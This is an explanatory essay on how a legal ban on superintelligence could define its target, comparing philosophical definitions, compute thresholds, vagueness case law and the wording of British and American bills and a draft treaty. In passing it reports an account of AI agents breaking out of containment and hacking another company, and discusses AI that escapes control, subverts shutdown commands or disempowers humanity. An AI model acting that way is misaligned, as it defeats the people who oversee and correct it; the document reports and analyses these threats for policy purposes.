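# Defining superintelligence for a legal ban

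## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that would forbid people to build artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than humans. Its supporters fear that nobody could control such AI, and many of them think it could lead to human extinction. The idea gained wide public attention on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published an open letter called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The number of signatures later passed 71,000.

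Within a year, legislators had taken up the idea. Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill in the United Kingdom Parliament on 8 September 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced another in the United States. Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI promotes the British bill, describes it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as the first in the world to prohibit superintelligence.

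### The Statement has no definition in it

The Statement's operative text is a single sentence. It calls for a ban on "the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. That sentence does not define superintelligence. The closest the Statement comes to a definition is in a preamble headed "Context", which says that AI companies hope to build, in the coming decade, AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

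A lawyer could try to read the preamble into the sentence below it, but that is harder because the institute's press release for the launch leaves the preamble out of what it calls the full statement. The release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the copy on the institute's site carries a later date), also gives a different definition, AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Law's reporter used a third wording, "vastly more capable than humans".

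A system that beats every living person at 70 out of 100 cognitive tasks and loses at the other 30 would be a superintelligence under a definition that says "most" tasks, but not under one that says "essentially all". Whether it would qualify under Bloomberg Law's wording is unclear, because "vastly" describes the size of the lead and the reporter gave no number of tasks.

The organisers were not drafting a statute, so it would be unfair to blame them too much for this. They said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and keeping the text short let people sign who agree on little else. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Some of them would probably not have signed if the text had included a page of definitions. But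 the signatories did not all understand the statement the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described it in the press release as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry took superintelligence to be uncontrollable by definition. If Fry is right, the ban could never be lifted, because lifting it requires scientists to agree that superintelligence can be built controllably.

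### What the word has meant

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates this as a strict condition that the machine's intelligence must far surpass every human's in every intellectual domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) is less strict about domains. It requires an intellect far smarter than "the best human brains" in nearly every field, and it counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields.

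Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* changed the wording again, defining a superintelligent mind as one that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Later work mostly copies this version, including *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). It omits the earlier phrase "best human brains", so readers can no longer tell whether the comparison is with experts or with ordinary people.

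The terms "greatly", "virtually" and "of interest" are precise enough for a philosopher, because the book's arguments don't depend on exactly where superintelligence begins. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a form "amenable to quantification", an objection that a prosecutor would share.

Reasonable definitions of superintelligence can disagree about whether a system qualifies. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) contrasts superintelligences with "savants", systems such as a pocket calculator that far exceed humans in only one or a few domains. Its example of a superintelligence is an imaginary system that beats humans in 17 domains out of 20. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, requires that in every cognitive domain a system be either significantly better than all humans or impossible to improve on. (The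 latter covers games like noughts and crosses, where perfect play only draws.) A system that trailed humans in three domains would not qualify under his definition.

Bostrom also distinguished three ways of being superintelligent:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far outstrips that of any existing thinking system.
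- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", so that it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, compares the forms of superintelligence to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It also shows how the forms can differ in their effects. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. Bostrom thought that any of the forms could eventually produce the others. This is awkward for a legislator because different acts lead to each form. Someone might reach speed superintelligence by running an existing model on faster chips, and collective superintelligence by running more copies of it. Neither involves training a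 new model, which is what most people picture when they hear "development".

Superintelligence is usually distinguished from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of mental work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. In the report's example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and an ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo plays the board game Go far better than any human, but it is not an ASI under this definition because it does nothing else.

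That leaves a large gap between the two levels. A system that matched human experts in every field but did not surpass them would fall in that gap, though Genewein and colleagues allow that one could arguably call it a form of superintelligence too. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) denies that there is any gap. It argues that humans have only a subset of the abilities a truly general intelligence would have, and that an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. Much of this disagreement is about the word "general", which *Human ≠ AGI* takes far more literally than Google DeepMind does. If AGI and superintelligence are the same, a ban on superintelligence would also ban AGI, which several large companies are openly trying to build.

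All of these are comparative definitions, which measure a system's performance against that of people. Miotti instead defines superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" that no human can control. This is close to a harm-based definition, which identifies a system by what it could do to the world.

### Training, compute and agents

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The numbers start out random. In pretraining, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. In post-training, developers adjust the same numbers further using other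 signals, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer or computer code that passes its tests. Developers don't write the model's abilities in by hand. They can forecast roughly how good a model will be, but they learn what it can do by testing it during and after training.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

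$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of words or word fragments in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion words or fragments takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is slightly above the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024.

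Lawmakers like training-compute thresholds because a developer can calculate the compute before training begins. But compute is only a proxy for the ability that worries them. Genewein and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a developer could match today's $10^{26}$ FLOP model in three years with about 1/27 of the compute. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more compute to reason before it answers.

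The model is the trained network by itself, in practice a file that anyone who has it can copy. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as a web browser, a memory, or a program that lets it run code and act on the results. People call a system an agent when it pursues a task over many steps without a human approving each one. A group of agents is many such copies working together. Miotti recounts that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked into another company.

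Writers on superintelligence have not settled whether the term covers groups as well as single systems. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that a network of computers could be a superintelligence, but he excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. He gave the example that one can't hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 his definition of collective superintelligence included groups, provided that they far outperformed every thinking system then in existence. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single ASI may be a collective of millions of running copies, and they set a very high bar for ASI partly to avoid having to distinguish an individual from a group.

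### The parts of a prohibition

A criminal prohibition must identify a forbidden object, the forbidden conduct towards it, and the mental element, meaning the state of mind that makes the conduct a crime. Somebody must be able to prove all three, and somebody must have the authority to decide. A typical law against heroin settles these five matters, but the Statement's one sentence is a slogan and does not.

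| Part | In a typical law against heroin | What the Statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A substance with a known chemical structure | How far above which humans must a system be, and at which tasks? |
| Conduct | Making, selling or possessing it | "Development" might begin with a research paper or only with a large training run, and might not cover a person who deploys or merely keeps a finished copy. |
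| Mental element | The accused knew that it was an illegal drug | A company that aims at superintelligence and fails, and a company that stumbles into it, could both be guilty or both be innocent. |
| Proof | A chemist tests a sample | The signatories name no test that would show a court that a system had crossed the line. |
| Decision-maker | A court, working from an official list of substances | The signatories name nobody to rule on whether a system counts, or on whether scientists have reached "broad" consensus. |

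These parts depend on one another. If the object is vague, a demanding mental element can protect people who had no idea they were close to producing it, and a regulator who rules on cases in advance can provide some of the same protection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who supports the Statement, reads it in a way that shows how much a drafter could rely on one part instead of another. He takes the signatories to mean, roughly, that nobody may take an action with "a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence". This version prohibits conduct because of its likely results, so a company could break the rule without producing superintelligence. He adds that the Statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, he argues, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

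### Outlawing a thing that nobody has built

When legislators first outlawed heroin, they knew what it was and what it did, and a chemist could compare a seized powder with a pure sample. A ban on superintelligence would have no such sample to rely on. When Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was asked on the Clearer Thinking podcast what he means by the word, he began by noting that "a bunch of people want a crisp definition".

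Researchers can work without a precise definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and argue that a coarse characterisation of artificial superintelligence is enough for their purpose, since what matters is that it lies well beyond artificial general intelligence. A court, however, has to decide whether the ban covers each system. Genewein and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to measure general ability above human level with any finite set of tests, so it might be hard to prove in court that a system is superintelligent, even after it has been built.

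Supporters of a ban argue that nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed. If they are right, a ban that took effect only when a court could examine one would come too late. The law would have to apply earlier, to a training run, a line of research or a weaker system, when the people involved can honestly disagree about where the work is leading. The earlier it applies, the more harmless work it stops. If it applies late, it depends on somebody recognising the last safe moment, and Genewein and colleagues warn that progress may be uneven and that nobody can rule out further acceleration.

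Mowshowitz's "substantial chance" deals with the timing by forbidding the act before the result occurs, but it makes guilt depend on a forecast. Two laboratories could carry out identical training runs, one convinced that superintelligence is decades away and the other that it is a year away, and a judge would have to decide which had the probability right. Each laboratory would also want to know how the judge would rule before it started training, and criminal courts generally expect a law to give people that kind of warning.

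## How precise must a prohibition be?

A criminal law has to be clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids, and for police, prosecutors and juries to apply the same rule to everybody. American lawyers call the first requirement fair notice and the second protection against arbitrary enforcement. A court can declare a statute that fails either one "void for vagueness". The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court considers the second more important, because without minimal guidelines officials can "pursue their personal predilections".

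A company could not tell whether its next model would be legal under a statute that banned AI "vastly more capable than humans", the wording Bloomberg Law's reporter used. A prosecutor who disliked the company could charge it but not a rival with a similar model.

Courts presume that a law passed by Congress is valid, and a few unclear borderline cases are not enough to invalidate it. *Vagueness Avoidance*, a law review article, observes that in most cases raising vagueness concerns, courts need not strike down the statute and can often read it narrowly instead. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Supreme Court sees nothing unfair in letting a person who deliberately goes close to the line of illegal conduct run the risk of crossing it.

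### Two uncertainties at once

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) best shows where tolerance for vague wording ends. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. Another statute raised the sentence to between 15 years and life for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". Its definition of that term ended with a catch-all for any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The courts had to decide whether Johnson's earlier crime of possessing a short-barrelled shotgun counted.

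Under the Court's precedents, judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, rather than look at what Johnson had done with the shotgun, and then decide whether that imagined case was risky enough. Nobody knew how to identify the ordinary case. When the Court had considered attempted burglary, some justices pictured a violent chase and others a householder shouting from a window while the burglar ran away. Nobody knew how much risk was enough, either. The Court thought that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but that together they left judges guessing. It had already decided four cases about the clause without finding a test that worked for later ones.

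The government replied that some crimes obviously qualify. The Court answered that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some cases. It had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly have been illegal. By the same logic, a superintelligence ban could still be too vague even if everyone agreed that it covered a machine able to cure every cancer in a weekend.

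Most comparative definitions of superintelligence contain a similar pair of uncertainties. Under Bostrom's 2014 wording, a court would need a way to measure cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest" and to decide how big a lead counts as "greatly" exceeding humans.

Mowshowitz's version, which forbids actions with "a substantial chance" of causing superintelligence, might do better. The U.S. Supreme Court took care to protect the dozens of laws that use phrases like "substantial risk", because almost all of them depend on how risky a defendant's actual conduct was on a particular occasion. A training run is a real event that leaves records. But a jury trying a developer would have to judge a disputed forecast, whereas jurors in a reckless driving case already know how cars kill people. A defence lawyer would certainly compare that forecast to the imaginary burglar.

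Three years later, in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar clause because it had the same two flaws. James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident from the Philippines, faced deportation after two burglary convictions. The government argued that a looser test should apply because deportation is a civil matter. Four justices answered that deportation is too severe a penalty for a looser test. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote, doubted that civil laws should generally get one. So a drafter can't count on avoiding the strict test by replacing prison with a civil penalty, such as an order to dissolve the company.

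### The European rule

The British bill would have to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 7 bars courts from convicting a person for an act that "did not constitute a criminal offence under national or international law" when it was committed. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) states the underlying principle that only the law can define a crime and prescribe a penalty.

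The European Court of Human Rights treats this as a question of foreseeability. According to *Article 7 European Convention on Human Rights*, a set of student notes on the case law, the court asks whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the risk of conviction, and whether the national courts followed a perceptible line of earlier decisions. Earlier decisions can therefore supply some of the precision that a statute lacks, but the first company tried under a superintelligence ban would have none to rely on.

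Courts are less sympathetic when professionals complain that a law is vague. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of illegally selling medicines. The products included vitamin C, and he argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. He lost, partly because people who carry on a trade can be expected to take special care over its legal risks and to get advice. Courts would presumably expect the same of AI companies, which employ many lawyers.

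It is hard to predict whether a court will find that a defendant could have foreseen that the law covered their conduct. ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) describes the case of a man convicted in Turkey of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. A chamber of the Strasbourg court found no violation of Article 7 in 2024, but the court's Grand Chamber found one in May 2026, by 11 votes to six. The ECBA is a European association of criminal lawyers and says it helped shape the judgment.

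The consequences also differ from those in America. A British court can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the convention, but it cannot strike the Act down.

### Drugs "substantially similar" to listed drugs

A chemist can slightly alter an illegal drug and sell a molecule that isn't on any official list. American law deals with this in two ways, as set out in the question before the U.S. Supreme Court in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Officials keep schedules of controlled substances and update them by rulemaking. The Analogue Act of 1986 also covers substances intended for human consumption whose chemical structure and effects are "substantially similar" to those of certain scheduled drugs.

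Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts" to a video store in Virginia. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth, and often labelled them "not for human consumption". At trial he argued that he had not known the law covered them. In the opinion, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, the Court held that prosecutors must prove knowledge and can do so in two ways:

- They can show that the defendant knew the substance was a controlled one, even if he had no idea which.
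- They can show that he knew the particular analogue he was dealing with and the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

McFadden also argued that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague unless the Court required more knowledge than that. The Court replied that a knowledge requirement already reduces vagueness, because it narrows the prohibition and limits prosecutors' discretion. This was a secondary remark, since the Court found the statute unambiguous, and it sent the case back to the appeal court without upholding the conviction. Still, the remark suggests that a drafter might defend an imprecise ban on superintelligence by applying it only to developers who know that their system meets the definition, since they could hardly claim that the ban surprised them.

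The defence is weaker when experts disagree about the fact the defendant is supposed to have known. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which a court found the analogue law too vague to apply because there was no scientific consensus on whether the substance was chemically similar to a listed drug. *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argued that appeal courts were using markedly different tests of similarity, and attributed the differences to both the wording of the Act and the lack of scientific agreement.

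Knowledge would also be harder to prove against a developer at the start of a training run, because the developer can only forecast what an untrained model will do. McFadden could learn what his powders did from the people who took them.

### Rifles with two features

Congress took nearly the opposite approach to guns in 1994, when it banned what it called semiautomatic assault weapons. The law named particular models and covered copies of them. It also had a test based on features. A semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two of these:

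- a folding or telescoping stock
- a pistol grip that stuck out conspicuously below the action
- a bayonet mount
- a flash suppressor, or a barrel threaded to take one
- a grenade launcher

Anyone holding a rifle could tell whether the 1994 US assault weapons ban covered it. Manufacturers could too, so they removed the bayonet mount and flash suppressor, kept the pistol grip, and went on selling rifles that fired the same ammunition just as fast. Congress let the ban expire in 2004.

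It's a little unfair to call this evasion, since the makers did what the law required of them. The trouble was that the listed features had little to do with how many people a rifle could kill. Some hunting rifles with traditional wooden stocks fired more powerful cartridges and stayed legal throughout. The same law also banned new magazines that held more than ten rounds, which was a better rule of the same kind. A gunman who has to reload more often gives people more chances to stop him, and no redesign could make a 30-round magazine hold ten rounds and 30 rounds at once. (Magazines made before the ban remained legal, which weakened it in a different way.)

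The features test and the magazine limit are bright lines, meaning rules that depend on a fact anyone can check. "Substantially similar" is an open standard, so someone has to judge each case. A bright line gives people very clear notice of what is banned, but they can design around it, and they will do so easily if the fact it depends on is only loosely connected to the harm. An open standard is harder to design around because a judge can look at what the new product actually does, but this also makes the outcome harder to predict.

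A threshold for training compute would be a bright line. If a law banned runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, a developer could stop at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ and have a model almost as capable, or wait for training methods that achieve more with the same compute. A ban on systems "substantially as capable as" a superintelligence would cover both cases, but the developer could not be sure beforehand whether the ban applied to its system.

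A vague prohibition also deters people from lawful work. The Supreme Court has long recognised that people stay much further from an unclear legal line than from a clearly marked one. Some supporters of a ban might welcome that, since they want developers to keep well away from superintelligence. But the effect is uneven, because a cautious university laboratory will stay much further back than a company that has a large legal budget and is willing to take risks.

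Drafters can combine a list of known cases with an open standard for whatever people invent next, as American drug law does. But the listed examples need to have something in common that a court can recognise. Justice Scalia pointed out in *Johnson* that the phrase "shades of red" is clear enough until somebody adds examples such as light pink, maroon and navy blue. An AI law that listed cyberattacks, persuasion and chess, followed by "any other capability of superintelligence", would have the same problem.

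### Licences and regulators

A licensing rule can usually be less precise than a criminal prohibition. Rice explains in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) set the pattern for American courts. They review criminal statutes and laws that threaten constitutional rights more strictly for vagueness, and are more lenient towards civil laws, economic regulation and laws that require a guilty state of mind. Publishing is a form of speech, so a ban that covered the publication of research could face a stricter test than one confined to training runs.

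In *Hoffman Estates*, an Illinois village required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Shops that sold them without one could be fined up to $500 a day. Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and pipes, sued instead of applying. Even the village's own officials were confused about which items the rule covered, but the Court upheld it because it clearly covered some of Flipside's stock, such as clips for smoking cannabis and pipes displayed near a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide*.

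The Court was also reassured that the village could clear up the remaining doubts by issuing regulations, and that it already let anyone petition for an official interpretation. An AI regulator could similarly let developers who are unsure about a planned run ask before starting it. The law could then use an open standard and reserve prison for people who went ahead without a licence, which is much easier to prove than superintelligence. But *Hoffman Estates* does not let drafters be as vague as they like. The village admitted that its rule was "quasi-criminal", and the Court said the rule might warrant a relatively strict test despite the small fines.

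### A treaty that doesn't define an explosion

A treaty's prohibition can be even less precise. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it doesn't define a nuclear explosion. The omission was deliberate. American negotiators had concluded that trying to write a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause trouble.

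The smallest yields would have caused the difficulty. Weapons scientists can run experiments in which nuclear material releases very little energy, and at one stage the United States wanted to keep the right to run experiments with yields up to about four pounds of TNT. In 1995 it backed "zero yield" instead, a term that does not appear in the treaty. The United States interprets this as forbidding any experiment that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction and allowing those that do not. Since 2019 American officials have accused Russia of running experiments that break this standard. Russia denies it, and such small releases of energy are very hard to detect from outside.

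Governments can live with this because a treaty works differently from a criminal statute. The parties negotiated the words themselves and can keep arguing about them through diplomats, and nobody goes to prison under the treaty directly. Clear cases also count for much more. In *Johnson* they could not save the law, but a test ban that stops every explosion large enough to shake a seismograph has done most of its job, even if states never agree about the four pounds. (The treaty has not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.)

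A superintelligence treaty could borrow this approach and leave borderline cases undefined, but even the clear cases would be harder to identify. By 1996 states had carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, so every negotiator knew what an ordinary nuclear explosion was. No government can point to an undisputed example of superintelligence. The treaty would also have to bind private companies, so each government would need a domestic law. If that law threatened developers with prison, courts in the United States and Europe would apply the same requirements of notice and foreseeability that they apply to any other criminal law.

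## How do the bills and draft treaties define superintelligence?

Drafters have mostly defined superintelligence by comparing it with people or by the harm it could do. They can also use a proxy threshold, such as a limit on training compute. Four legal texts written between September 2025 and September 2026 combine these methods in different ways.

The earliest of these bills and draft treaties is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*). It would set up tests of advanced AI rather than ban superintelligence. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement to stop anyone building superintelligence. The bill that Sobel took to the UK Parliament began as the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign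 group ControlAI with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*).

Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence in their proposed US ban between *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of 3 September 2026, and their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill as introduced.

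| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 (September 2025) | AI that can operate by itself for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition across most domains, and could potentially modify itself to escape human control | Comparative, with added conditions about autonomy and control |
| Draft international agreement (November 2025) | AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Comparative and harm-based in a single test |
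| UK bill (September 2026) | AI that can seriously damage the country's security because it can overcome the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Harm-based |
| US ban, summary of 3 September 2026 | AI that can "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to; or AI that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Comparative or harm-based |
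| US ban, release of 23 September 2026 | AI that "exceeds" humans across "most domains"; or AI that could destroy or disempower humanity | Comparative or harm-based |
| US ban as introduced, in Stan's account | AI that beats humans in most domains or tasks; or AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Comparative or harm-based |

None of the four texts defines superintelligence by a proxy. The three that would ban superintelligence do use proxies in their rules for weaker systems.

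### How the American wording changed

The first version of the American ban, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September, would have counted a system that only equalled people as superintelligence. Google DeepMind's researchers would call such a system AGI, so the ban would probably have covered AGI too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban would probably have applied to Astra.

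By 23 September they had removed the word "match" and replaced "a broad range of domains" with "most domains". Suppose that a court accepted a list of 100 tasks as a fair sample of what people can do:

- A system that equals people at 90 tasks and loses at ten was superintelligent under the first wording. It isn't under the second, because it doesn't exceed anyone.
- A system that beats people at 40 tasks and loses at 60 was arguably superintelligent under the first wording, if the 40 came from many different fields. It isn't under the second, because 40 is not most of 100.
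- A system that narrowly beats people at 55 tasks and loses badly at 45 is superintelligent under both.

As its sponsors and Stan describe it, the American bill sets a low threshold for superintelligence compared with Bostrom's 2014 definition. A system need only outperform humans by some margin in more than half of all domains. If "human" means an ordinary person, which the release leaves open, the bill's threshold for superintelligence is barely above Google DeepMind's threshold for AGI.

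This low threshold has one legal advantage. Bostrom's wording contains two uncertainties, similar to the two in *Johnson*. A court applying the American bill wouldn't have to decide how big a lead is enough, because any lead would qualify, but it would still have to decide what a domain is and how to count domains. The disadvantage is that the bill would permanently outlaw some systems far weaker than the ones its sponsors describe when they talk about human extinction.

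Stan's account has "domains or tasks" where the press release has only "domains", and the extra words could matter. If a list of 1,000 tasks covered ten domains, and 600 of the tasks were in software, a system that beat people at every software task and nothing else would lead in only one domain but in most of the tasks. It would therefore be a superintelligence under Stan's wording but not under the press release's.

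The later release also lacks a phrase from the summary of 3 September, which covered an AI system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities. A developer can use post-training to make a very capable model refuse certain requests, but someone else can often undo that with a little more training. Under the first wording, the developer couldn't defend itself by pointing to the refusals. Without the phrase, it could argue that the court should look only at the version it released. Stan doesn't mention the phrase either. If the bill no longer contains it, the sponsors should probably put it back.

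Sanders and Casar changed the harm-based part less. The summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowering humanity, and the release drops "undermining". This is an improvement, because a network of automated accounts that spread lies about where to vote might undermine a government, but nobody would think it superintelligent. Sanders and Casar also added destruction alongside disempowerment.

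The release is looser than the bill in another way. It covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", but Stan and the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), both describe a system able to plan such a thing and carry it out. A model that designs a deadly virus at a terrorist's request might not meet this stricter test, because the terrorist does the planning and the releasing. The bill deals with such models separately. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

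The loosest definition is in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office for the 3 September announcement. It described a ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence or could overthrow governments, "or systems that have dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". Read literally, this would ban even a fairly unintelligent program that had learned to ignore shutdown commands. Under the summary published that day, the new federal agency would instead supervise companies in removing that ability. A press release has no legal force, but most people who support or oppose the bill will have read something like it rather than the bill.

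### "Or" in one bill, "and" in the other

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, used some of the same language a year earlier. It also refers to AI that can match or exceed human cognition, and it already had "most domains" where the first American summary had "a broad range". But it joins its conditions with "and", so a system has to operate autonomously for long periods, reach human level across most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that get around human control.

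A system that answered any scientific question better than any living scientist, but could only answer questions and couldn't act by itself for even an afternoon, would not count as a superintelligence under S. 2938. It would count under the Sanders-Casar bill if its lead extended to most domains, because a system needs to meet only one half of that bill's definition, either the comparative half or the harm-based half. The harm-based half can add systems to the ban, but it can't exempt a harmless system that meets the comparative half.

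Drafters should join the conditions of a definition with "or" if they mainly fear missing a system that should be banned, and with "and" if they fear banning useful products. But each condition added with "and" gives the defence something else to dispute. For example, a company could argue that its system was not autonomous because an employee approved each of its plans.

The two bills also use their definitions for different purposes. S. 2938 would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI, including, according to LegisLetter, systems moving towards superintelligence. An official who wrongly included a system would waste some time and money on testing. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the same mistake could contribute to a prison sentence. Wording that is good enough for an evaluation programme may not be good enough for a criminal penalty, so it is a little worrying that the two bills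 share so much of it.

### The British bill does not mention human intelligence

ControlAI's definition in the British bill is based on the damage a system can do to national security, not on a comparison with people. A prosecutor would have to show that an AI system "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", and that it can do this because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they do their jobs. These authorities are the armed forces, the Government, the intelligence services and the police.

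The list does not include Parliament or the courts, so a system whose only dangerous ability was to paralyse the courts would fall outside the definition unless it also stopped the police or the Government from working.

The bill also requires a link between the damage and the authorities, which narrows the definition further. If an electricity company let an unreliable AI system run the national grid, the system could damage national security by blacking out the country for a month. It still wouldn't be a superintelligence under the bill, because the danger comes from its incompetence and not from an ability to defeat the police or the army. A program that was very good at breaking into military and police networks, but at nothing else, might be one. Most people wouldn't call that program a superintelligence, but it may be closer to what the drafters fear than a machine that writes better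 novels than any human.

The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers", which covers essentially every modern model. It does not define "serious damage" or "security", so British judges would have to interpret those terms.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition after Sobel introduced the bill. It differs from the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". This should not change the meaning, since the singular normally includes the plural in British statutes.

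Sobel had proposed another harm-based definition before this one. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an amendment of his that defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under that definition, a prosecutor would have had to prove that an AI could upend international stability. The 2026 bill requires evidence only about Britain, which a British court could assess more easily.

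But a definition based on damage to the United Kingdom doesn't suit an international agreement. The bill would oblige the Home Secretary to seek one for "the worldwide prohibition" of superintelligent systems, using that same definition. An AI that could overpower the French army but not the British one would be legal, so France could hardly sign. Negotiators could easily fix this by referring to the security of any party to the agreement. They would then need a common list of authorities for countries that divide power between their police, armies and governments in very different ways.

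### The draft international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement avoids that difficulty by making all of humanity the possible victim. Under the agreement, an AI counts as superintelligent if its cognitive performance is superhuman enough that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The harm-based half of the American bill is very similar.

This definition compares the system with humans and adds a harm criterion, which almost entirely determines what the definition covers. The drafters don't say how far the system must exceed humans, or at which tasks, except that it must exceed them by enough to be able to kill everyone. An inspector would therefore have to judge whether a particular system could defeat all human resistance, which she couldn't safely test directly. She wouldn't need to count the domains in which it outperforms humans.

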